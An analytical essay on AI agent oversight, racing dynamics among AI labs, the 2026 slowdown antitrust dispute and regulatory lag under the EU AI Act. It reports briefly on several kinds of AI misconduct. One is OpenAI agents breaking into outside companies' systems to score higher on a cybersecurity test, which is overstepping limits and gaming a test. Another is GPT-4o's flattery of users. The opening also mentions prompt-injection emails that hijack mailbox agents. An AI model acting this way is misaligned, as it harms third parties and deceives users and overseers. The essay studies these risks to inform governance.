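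The calculation also assumes that the next use will be like the earlier ones. Challenger's last launch was colder than the conditions the engineers were willing to vouch for, so even a long record of warmer launches would not have been enough to judge whether it was safe. An agent's record can similarly become irrelevant after its model is updated or it is connected to something new.

Attackers make the record an even poorer guide. Unlike a software fault, an attacker can wait until the user has stopped looking. A mailbox agent may have run for a year without trouble because nobody had yet sent it a malicious email, and the more people use the agent, the more an attacker gains by writing one. Such attacks can also hit many users at once. If the self-copying attack that Willison fears ever spread, thousands of people who had never had an incident could have one in the same week, and nobody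 could have predicted it by averaging their past experience.

Reading every prompt is not always worthwhile. Suppose that reading one properly takes 15 seconds and that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. A reviewer would spend about 42 hours reading for each dangerous prompt. If the typical damage takes two hours to repair, the reading wastes time, as Herley argued much security advice does. If the damage is the loss of a customer database, the 42 hours may be well spent. A sensible reviewer would therefore check easily undone actions less closely and stay careful about the rest, but a long series of identical prompts makes it hard to treat the two differently.

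### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

Anthropic interprets its February data more favourably. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to intervene later. Experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users have changed how they supervise, possibly for the better, because good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters.

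The division of work between people and agents fits this interpretation. In its June study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Together with the 39% rejection rate for plans, this suggests that people are still supervising, but concentrate on the choices they care about and understand best.

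The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks, for three reasons:

- **Most interruptions are not about danger.** The commonest reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the data do not show how many.
- **Longer turns contain more actions.** If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, stopping 9% of them amounts to slightly fewer interruptions per action than stopping 5% of the beginner's.
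- **Some actions finish before anyone can stop them.** A user can interrupt an hour of misguided programming after ten minutes, but cannot recall an email once the agent has sent it.

How much the last point matters depends on how common irreversible actions are. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and judged that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the firm with 25,000 approvals a day would still have 200 irreversible actions daily. If someone reads the request, requiring approval can stop such an action before it happens, whereas interrupting the agent afterwards can't undo it.

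In the same sample, some form of human involvement appeared to fall as tasks got harder, from 87% of actions in the simplest tasks to 67% in complex ones. Anthropic considers these figures upper limits, because its classifier sometimes detected a human where there was none. The fall may not reflect growing trust, since approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude makes up for a little of the fall by stopping to ask for clarification. In the most complex Claude Code tasks, it did this more than twice as often as in the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But hidden instructions from an attacker may not make an agent unsure, in which case it would not stop to ask about them.

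Anthropic goes further and argues that people trust agents too little. It describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than they get in practice. Half of all Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted only about 45 minutes in January 2026, although that was nearly double their length three months earlier. By comparison, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3.

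The staff figures are the stronger evidence here, because less intervention appears to have come with better results, though the models were improving at the same time. The comparison with METR's estimate is much weaker. As Anthropic acknowledges, the five hours measure how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs, and METR's tests had no real-world consequences. An agent that fails half the time may be well worth using on a draft program that its user can test and throw away, but that failure rate would be unacceptable for payments. Many turns may also be short because the user had only a small task.

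Whether people give agents too much freedom or too little depends on what the agent can damage and how soon someone would find out. Programmers can test code before they release it, so they can often supervise an agent well by letting it finish and then checking the result. Anthropic expects the shift away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

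## How does competition lead companies to deploy early?

A company that knows its product needs more testing may still release it, because a rival could win its customers while the tests run. Suppose two companies have nearly finished similar AI products, and each can either test its product for a few more months or release it immediately. The table shows one company's profit, in invented units, for each combination of choices.

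| | Rival tests | Rival ships early |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 10 | 4 |
| Company ships early | 14 | 6 |

In this example, a company earns more by shipping early whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival tests, and 6 instead of 4 if the rival also ships early. The rival has the same payoffs, so both ship early and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

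A penalty of 5 for shipping early changes the payoffs. If only one company ships early, it earns 9, which is less than the 10 it would get by testing. If both ship early, each earns 1, and either could earn 4 by testing instead. Testing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither company incurs the penalty.

A smaller penalty may deter only one of the two companies from shipping early. With a penalty of 3, shipping early earns a company 11 if its rival tests but only 3 if its rival also ships early. Each company then wants to do the opposite of the other, so one will probably test while the other ships early.

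Companies that compete repeatedly may not need a penalty to keep them testing. Suppose each company tests until the other ships early, then ships early in every later round. A company that cheats by shipping early gains 4 in the first round and loses 4 in every later one, so testing is at least as good as cheating if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. But this works only if each company can tell whether the other really tested. That is hard to tell from public release dates, because companies usually don't disclose how thorough their tests were.

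The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. Customers may gain from having a useful product months sooner, and people who never bought it may suffer from its faults. So the game can explain why companies ship earlier than they would like, but it can't be used to determine whether they ship too early for society.

### A race with one winner

In the table, the slower company still earns something. The pressure to deploy early would be stronger if the first developer of a very powerful AI system gained far more than anyone else, as some people expect. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016, models that situation.

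In their model, *n* teams race to build the first such AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

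The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, which has probability 1/*n*. No team wants to change its safety level once the gain and the loss are equal:

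*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If this formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

In the formula, extra teams are dangerous because they make each team less likely to win, so its own precautions are less likely to matter, but the advantage it gets from cutting them stays the same.

Information about capabilities can also raise the danger. The next table applies the model's formulas to teams with maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a capability range of μ = 2.

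| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. If every team's capabilities are public, the leading team cuts its precautions whenever the second team is close behind. Teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities have neither reason to cut safety.

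Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer. With μ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot, making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private.

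The model describes a single race in which each team makes one choice. In business, a company can often repair a faulty product, the loser of one round may win the next, and customers or courts can punish the winner. The teams in the model also can't negotiate, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims as ways to reduce the risk. The percentages depend on assumptions about how safety trades off against speed, so they are useful for seeing what raises or lowers the risk, but not for estimating its size.

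### Slowing down alone or together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the speed of development between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each AI lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, but a lab that arrives sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize.

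In Gan's model, when three labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the labs all followed a rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. The model shows what might drive such a race if it happens, and how different policies would affect it.

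In the model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they decided together. This is partly because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The larger reason is that a lab that delays alone loses some of its chance of winning the prize to the others, while nobody's chance changes if every lab arrives a month later.

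Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly. Adding labs speeds up the race. Going from two labs to four shortens the period from about 28 months to about 15 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%.

Better safety research also reduces risk less than one would expect, because the labs would respond by racing faster. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but only to 66% once the labs sped up.

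Gan also finds that labs would slow to the jointly chosen pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. A lab that has to share every discovery can't get ahead of its rivals, so hurrying gains it nothing. This is consistent with the result from Armstrong and colleagues, who model a different kind of openness, in which a lab that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Real publication is slower and less complete than in Gan's model, which also leaves out the foreign competitors that the findings would reach.

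### An experiment with paired players

Models rely on assumptions about how people respond to incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and analysed data from 338 of them. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one other person, and in every round each chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development.

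A safe choice moved the company forward by one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more in that round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

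The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants made unsafe choices 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% of the time in the 90% group.

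The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not playing as their original model had predicted. That group chose "Unsafe" 64.0% of the time. The difference is hard to interpret because the groups played one after another over about a year and were not alike. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that participants were more likely to choose "Unsafe" after their rival had just done so. In one of the simpler analyses, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

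The evidence that players who fall behind make more unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose "Unsafe" more often mainly when both players had chosen "Safe" in the previous round, and even then the result was significant in only one of the two full analyses. But among players who had just chosen "Unsafe", the estimated chance of choosing it again was higher for those who were ahead.

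The payoffs help explain why people watched their rivals. With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose "Safe" could expect 59 units each, compared with 27 if both always chose "Unsafe". If one was always safe and the other always unsafe, the safe player could expect 5 and the unsafe player 49. Playing safely was therefore the better choice only for someone who trusted the other player to do the same. Trust makes no difference in the opening game, because shipping early is always more profitable.

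A laboratory game like this can show that people react to a rival when they know the exact rules and rewards, but not how often companies cut corners. Participants played for a few pounds, and an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself caused the unsafe choices. For that, the researchers would have needed a group that developed the same technology without a rival.

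### What developers have done

Many experts expect competition to affect real developers too. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who estimated that, without extra precautions, competitive dynamics would have a 16.6% chance, on average, of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Developers' disclosures about particular releases provide more direct evidence than this collective judgement.

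On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using at the time. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained its decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' vague doubt against good results. It released the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

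OpenAI had also favoured user approval in training, by adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers. It concluded that this had probably made the model more likely to flatter users. The company later promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user ratings were good.

This is good evidence that signs of popularity can outweigh a warning nobody has measured. It is weaker evidence of a race, because OpenAI does not say in its account that a competitor's plans affected the date. Competition may still have mattered indirectly, since a company that fears losing users has more reason to trust ratings.

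In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities, down from several months in the past. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Both accounts could be true. An automated test can do in an hour what once took a week, but it finds only what its designers thought to look for. The number of days spent on testing is therefore a poor measure of its quality. A better measure would be the number of serious faults found after release that longer testing would have caught, but outsiders usually can't count these.

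### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules take competition into account. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety rules for their most advanced models in 2025. Most of these rules are voluntary, so a company has to decide what to do if a competitor ignores similar rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

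The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause. If a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without adequate protection, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the earlier commitment to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell short, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

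The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, withholding it may protect nobody, and the company that withholds it loses money and influence it could have used for safety. A conditional promise can also encourage restraint. In the repeated version of the opening game, each company tests because the other would stop testing if it skipped its own tests.

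But a conditional promise works only if the company knows what its rivals are doing. If it wrongly believes that a competitor has cut its safeguards, it may cut its own, and the competitor may then do the same in response. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could see what their rival had chosen, while an AI company has to judge from a product, some published tests and rumours. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the change and announce it reduces this danger, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

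### The dispute over slowing down together

Companies that fear slowing down alone could agree to do it together, but agreements between competitors may be illegal. This became a practical problem in 2026, when several leading developers began to talk openly about slowing down.

That summer, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause training its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developers might have to pace their progress so that society could prepare. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". In a statement quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote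 that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together. He wrote that the government should at least issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day, according to the lawsuit that followed. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that his company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

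Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. OpenAI's policy chief had strengthened that argument by confirming that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

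The plaintiffs object to a private agreement between powerful competitors that no public body has approved. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

In the opening game, both companies earn more if they agree to test. But companies also earn more if they agree to raise prices or stop improving their products, and antitrust law exists to prevent such agreements. This is a hard question because outsiders may not be able to tell whether companies are delaying a product for safety or to save money.

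The terms of an agreement between developers can help show whether it mainly serves safety or restricts competition. If two developers agree to run the same test for dangerous abilities and hold back any model that fails, they give up little competition, because either can still release a better model as soon as it passes. An agreement to release only one new model a year would restrict competition even if every model were safe. Amodei's proposal is hard to defend by this standard alone, because its purpose was to slow progress. Its defenders would have to argue that speed is itself the danger, as it is in Gan's model.

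Critics doubt that developers need a legal exemption to hold safety talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure the talks until the government takes the lead. Clear guidance from regulators could help even if the law already permits such talks, because a company's lawyers may forbid anything that might lead to a lawsuit.

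Some officials saw the race as a benefit. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, said the country was "blessed" to have at least five leading AI labs that kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). This is the usual economic view of competition, and it is probably right about price and quality. It is less convincing for harms to people who are not customers, because no lab gains business by preventing those harms.

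On September 29 the White House announced an accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. The companies promised safety controls and audits, but the accord contains no penalties and doesn't address the speed of development. Gan therefore expects companies to keep racing as fast as before, though the audits could still make each step safer.

### Companies that buy AI

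Competition also affects the companies that use AI. They may fear that a rival will cut its costs or serve customers faster, and some have responded by requiring their staff to use AI.

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, published a memo that made using AI a basic expectation of every employee. Teams that wanted to hire first had to show why AI couldn't do the work, and the company added questions about AI use to its performance reviews. Later that month Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, told staff that the company could not wait for the technology to be perfect and would rather "take occasional small hits on quality than move slowly and miss the moment".

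Von Ahn's memo is unusually clear evidence that a company deliberately chose to adopt AI before every problem was solved. The choice may have been sensible, because a poor exercise in a language course does little harm and the company can correct it quickly, but the same policy would be much harder to justify in a hospital.

Other employers set deadlines or targets. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who did not and had no good reason. He wanted AI to write more than half of the company's code by October, but said people had to review and understand it. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consultancy Accenture was tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools and would consider their use of the tools when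 deciding promotions.

A usage target can lead workers to use a tool they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a tool saves a worker $5 of time a day but exposes them to $10 of personal risk. If using it also improves their chance of promotion by an amount worth $8 a day, they will use it, even though it is no more useful or safe than before. Counting logins makes this worse because it rewards opening the tool for a task it does badly as much as using it well.

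Mandates can also make use safer. An employer that requires AI usually has to provide it, and staff with a good approved tool have less reason to paste company data into an unapproved one. A target that counted both use of approved tools and errors could therefore encourage safer use than one that counted only logins.

These examples do not show how common mandates are, because they come from technology companies and a consultancy, whose leaders have reasons to look enthusiastic about AI. In IBM's broader *2025 CEO Study*, 64% of the 2,000 chief executives surveyed said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only 37% agreed that it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology. They reported that only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return in recent years.

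IBM sells AI and advice on using it, and the question was about uncertain value, not untested risks. Still, the two answers together suggest that many executives buy AI earlier than they think wise because they expect others to do the same. Like the people in the experiment, they seem to be driven more by what they see or fear from rivals than by a taste for risk.

Buyers may also be wrong about how much they lose by waiting. A developer that releases second may find that customers have already chosen its rival. But a law firm that adopts a drafting tool six months after its competitors can usually buy a better version of the same tool, and will have lost few clients by then. The opening game applies to buyers only if early adoption takes business from those who wait.

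### When the market rewards caution

Competition can also favour the more careful company. Customers may refuse to buy an unreliable product, a court may make the seller pay for the harm it causes, and one public failure may reduce sales of the company's other products. Each of these acts like the penalty in the opening game.

One example is Microsoft's Recall, which takes frequent pictures of a computer's screen so that users can search for things they saw earlier. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to release it the following month, but postponed the release after security researchers showed how easily an intruder could read the stored data. When Recall became widely available in April 2025, it was off by default and had stronger protection. Apple similarly delayed a more personal version of its assistant Siri in March 2025, and later explained that it had not met the company's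 quality standard.

In both cases the company already had many customers to lose, and those customers could understand the problem. Neither case shows that market pressure makes companies cautious early enough, since Microsoft was weeks from releasing Recall when outsiders exposed its flaws, and Apple had already advertised the Siri features to people buying its phones.

AI developers have also held back products because of dangers to people other than their customers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies still released the models with these safeguards.

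Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, keeping it from general use because it was so good at finding security flaws. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). This suggests that a leading company can afford to restrict a valuable product, but that doing so may delay wider access to similar capabilities only briefly. Even a few weeks can help if the people who maintain important software use them to fix flaws.

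Whether reputation and liability are enough depends on how likely a company is to bear the cost of its failures. In the opening game, suppose that shipping early brings a 10% chance of a serious failure that would cost the company 50. The expected cost is 5, and both companies test even without a regulator. If customers and courts trace only half of such failures to the company, the expected cost falls to 2.5. If one company tests, the other can then earn 11.5 by shipping early, so at least one probably will. The market is therefore most likely to reward caution about failures that appear quickly and are easy to trace, such as a crash or a wrong bill. It gives much weaker protection against a slow leak of private data, or harm to someone who never learns which product caused it.

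## Why do laws and standards arrive after the tools?

The European Commission proposed a law on AI in April 2021. Its main requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, will start to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. A law can make companies pay for harm that market prices don't reflect, but only once it applies. Scholars disagree about whether such delays result from how law and technology develop or from governments' choices.

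### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn named this delay *cultural lag* in *Social Change* (1922). It is the time between a change in material culture, such as machines and buildings, and the matching change in adaptive culture, his term for the laws, customs and institutions that people use to manage material culture.

His main example was industrial accidents. Injured workers could recover money only from someone who had been negligent, a rule that worked tolerably well when most people used hand tools and accidents were rare. Factories made accidents common, with about 25,000 deaths a year in the United States by 1913, but for decades injured workers still had to sue. An official commission in Ohio found an average delay of more than a year, and legal expenses took between 10% and 50% of the awards. In the 1910s most states passed workers' compensation laws, which paid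 the injured without a lawsuit over fault.

Measuring how late a law arrived requires knowing when it was passed, which is usually easy to find, and when society first needed it, which is a matter of judgement. Ogburn estimated that American forest conservation came at least 25 years late, but admitted that it was hard to say when it should have begun. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the concept of lag as subjective, but it stayed popular because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Calling an AI law five years late also involves a judgement about when it was due.

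### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why acting earlier is not a simple solution. Early on, people can change a technology but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, lock-in has made the technology slow and expensive to change.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted their effect on city air. By the time the pollution was obvious, whole economies relied on cars.

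Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to predict the effects of a new technology, so he recommended that governments make decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage and costs little to undo. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes related advice that later writers have often neglected, such as keeping several technologies available and relying less on experts committed to one of them. Collingridge was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, features he found in nuclear power and the space shuttle.

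An employer could apply this advice to an AI tool that screens job applications by renting the tool monthly, having recruiters read a sample of the rejected applications, and keeping the old process running. If the tool proved unfair, the employer could drop it within weeks. An employer that had signed a five-year contract and dismissed its recruiters would find the same mistake much harder to correct.

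Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that keeping decisions correctable, as Collingridge advised, costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend without some prediction. Suppose keeping the old hiring process in reserve costs $50,000 and would save $500,000 if the employer had to drop the tool. The reserve is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 10%. An employer who has no idea whether the chance is 1% or 30% can't use Collingridge's advice to decide.

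Croy answered that prediction is a matter of degree. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908. He suggested developing some correctable options without requiring every technology to be correctable. Partial foresight describes AI better than complete ignorance does. In 2018, for example, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs, so European lawmakers had good reason to worry about such tools in 2021.

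AI products also differ in how easy they are to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, recommends considering what people know about a risk separately from how well they can control it. OpenAI could quickly withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because the model ran on the company's own servers. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, even if it understands the problem well.

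### The pacing problem

The *pacing problem* usually means that technology is pulling further ahead of the law. This is a stronger claim than Ogburn's, because his lag could stay the same length. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, set out the argument. Marchant, a law professor, wrote that technology was accelerating while legislatures were often deadlocked, regulators were slow to revise their rules and courts took years. As a result, some technologies had outdated rules and others had no meaningful rules.

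Marchant supported the claim that law is falling further behind technology by citing measures of technical progress, such as a 100,000-fold fall in the cost of reading DNA over a decade. But cheaper sequencing raises much the same questions about privacy and insurance as before, though for many more people, so legal problems do not multiply as fast as the cost falls. The evidence that law often comes late is therefore stronger than the evidence that the delay is growing.

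*Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) gives ChatGPT as a recent example of the pacing problem. People were using it in education, law and health care within months of its release, before most institutions had any policy on it.

### Where the time goes

A law takes several steps to protect anyone, and each step is slow for a different reason. First, someone has to notice the harm. Suppose an AI hiring tool passes 50% of men and 45% of equally qualified women. Each rejected woman sees only her own rejection. An investigator would need data on about 1,600 men and 1,600 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. An employer with 200 applicants a year would need 16 years to collect that data, although a vendor with hundreds of customers could do it in weeks.

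Someone then has to trace the cause. A real employer's figures might differ between men and women because of the tool, the wording of the advertisement or the applicants' experience, and the vendor may hold the data needed to tell which. Currie and colleagues add that many regulators lack the technical skill to examine such systems. A finding about one use may also not apply to another, since a chatbot that poses little risk in customer service may be dangerous if people ask it for mental-health advice.

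Lawmakers have many problems to deal with, so even a well-understood one may have to wait, but a scandal can shorten the wait. Around the beginning of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The EU was already amending its AI law, and lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that produce such images. They reached a deal in May, and the ban took effect on December 2, about 11 months after the scandal. Finding the harm and its cause took almost no time because the victims could recognise themselves and knew which product had made the images. People whom a hiring tool rejects unfairly can't tell that they were harmed or which product was responsible.

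### How the EU wrote its AI Act

Drafting a law takes longer when no suitable bill is already in progress. The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It would ban a few uses, set strict requirements for a list of high-risk uses, and apply light rules or none to the rest.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The same system can rank job applicants, write poems or answer medical questions, so regulators can't classify it by a single intended use. The Council, which represents the EU's national governments, was already working on provisions for general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, and adopted its position six days after the release. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of the underlying models. Negotiators agreed in December 2023 on a text that included a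 chapter on general-purpose models, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

The EU proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Currie and colleagues write that the release of generative AI spurred the EU to create the Act, but more precisely, it changed what the Act contained. The Act took about three years to go from proposal to adoption, which is not unusually slow, since the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, took more than four. Much of the delay comes from how the EU makes any large law, however fast the technology is moving.

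The Act's duties start in stages so that companies and regulators can prepare. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and set new dates for high-risk AI.

| Start date | Rules | Original start date |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | Unchanged |
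| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | New in 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 |

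Delay at this stage can do more harm than the same delay earlier, because more people are using the tools. Suppose a tool affects one million people in its first year and the number doubles annually. The yearly totals for the first three years add up to seven million, and the fourth year's total is eight million. If the tool does more good than harm, the benefits grow in the same way.

A late start date can also encourage early release. Under the amended Act, a company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline may keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. A developer that is nearly ready in November 2027 therefore has a reason to release before December. Since AI products change often, many may not keep the exemption for long.

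Finally, enforcing the rules adds further delay. Developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. Some national governments were also late in setting up the authorities that will supervise high-risk AI. If national authorities ask the EU's AI Office to investigate a system that only the office may supervise, it has up to four months to tell them whether it will.

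### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The EU's official reasons for the postponement were mainly practical. The Act sets general requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and technical standards are supposed to turn these into something engineers can test. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. Without such a standard, the company has to work out for itself what is enough, and a regulator may later disagree.

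The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. According to the European Parliament, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others for high-risk AI were still in development. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the August 2026 date without standards or working national authorities would raise companies' costs too much.

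Despite these problems, the EU had alternatives to the postponement. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing, though the news service MLex reported that the Commission was not considering mandatory ones (*EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*). The EU could also have kept the original date and promised not to fine companies that made a reasonable effort to comply. But officials may write worse specifications than engineers do, and companies might have had to change their systems again once the standards appeared.

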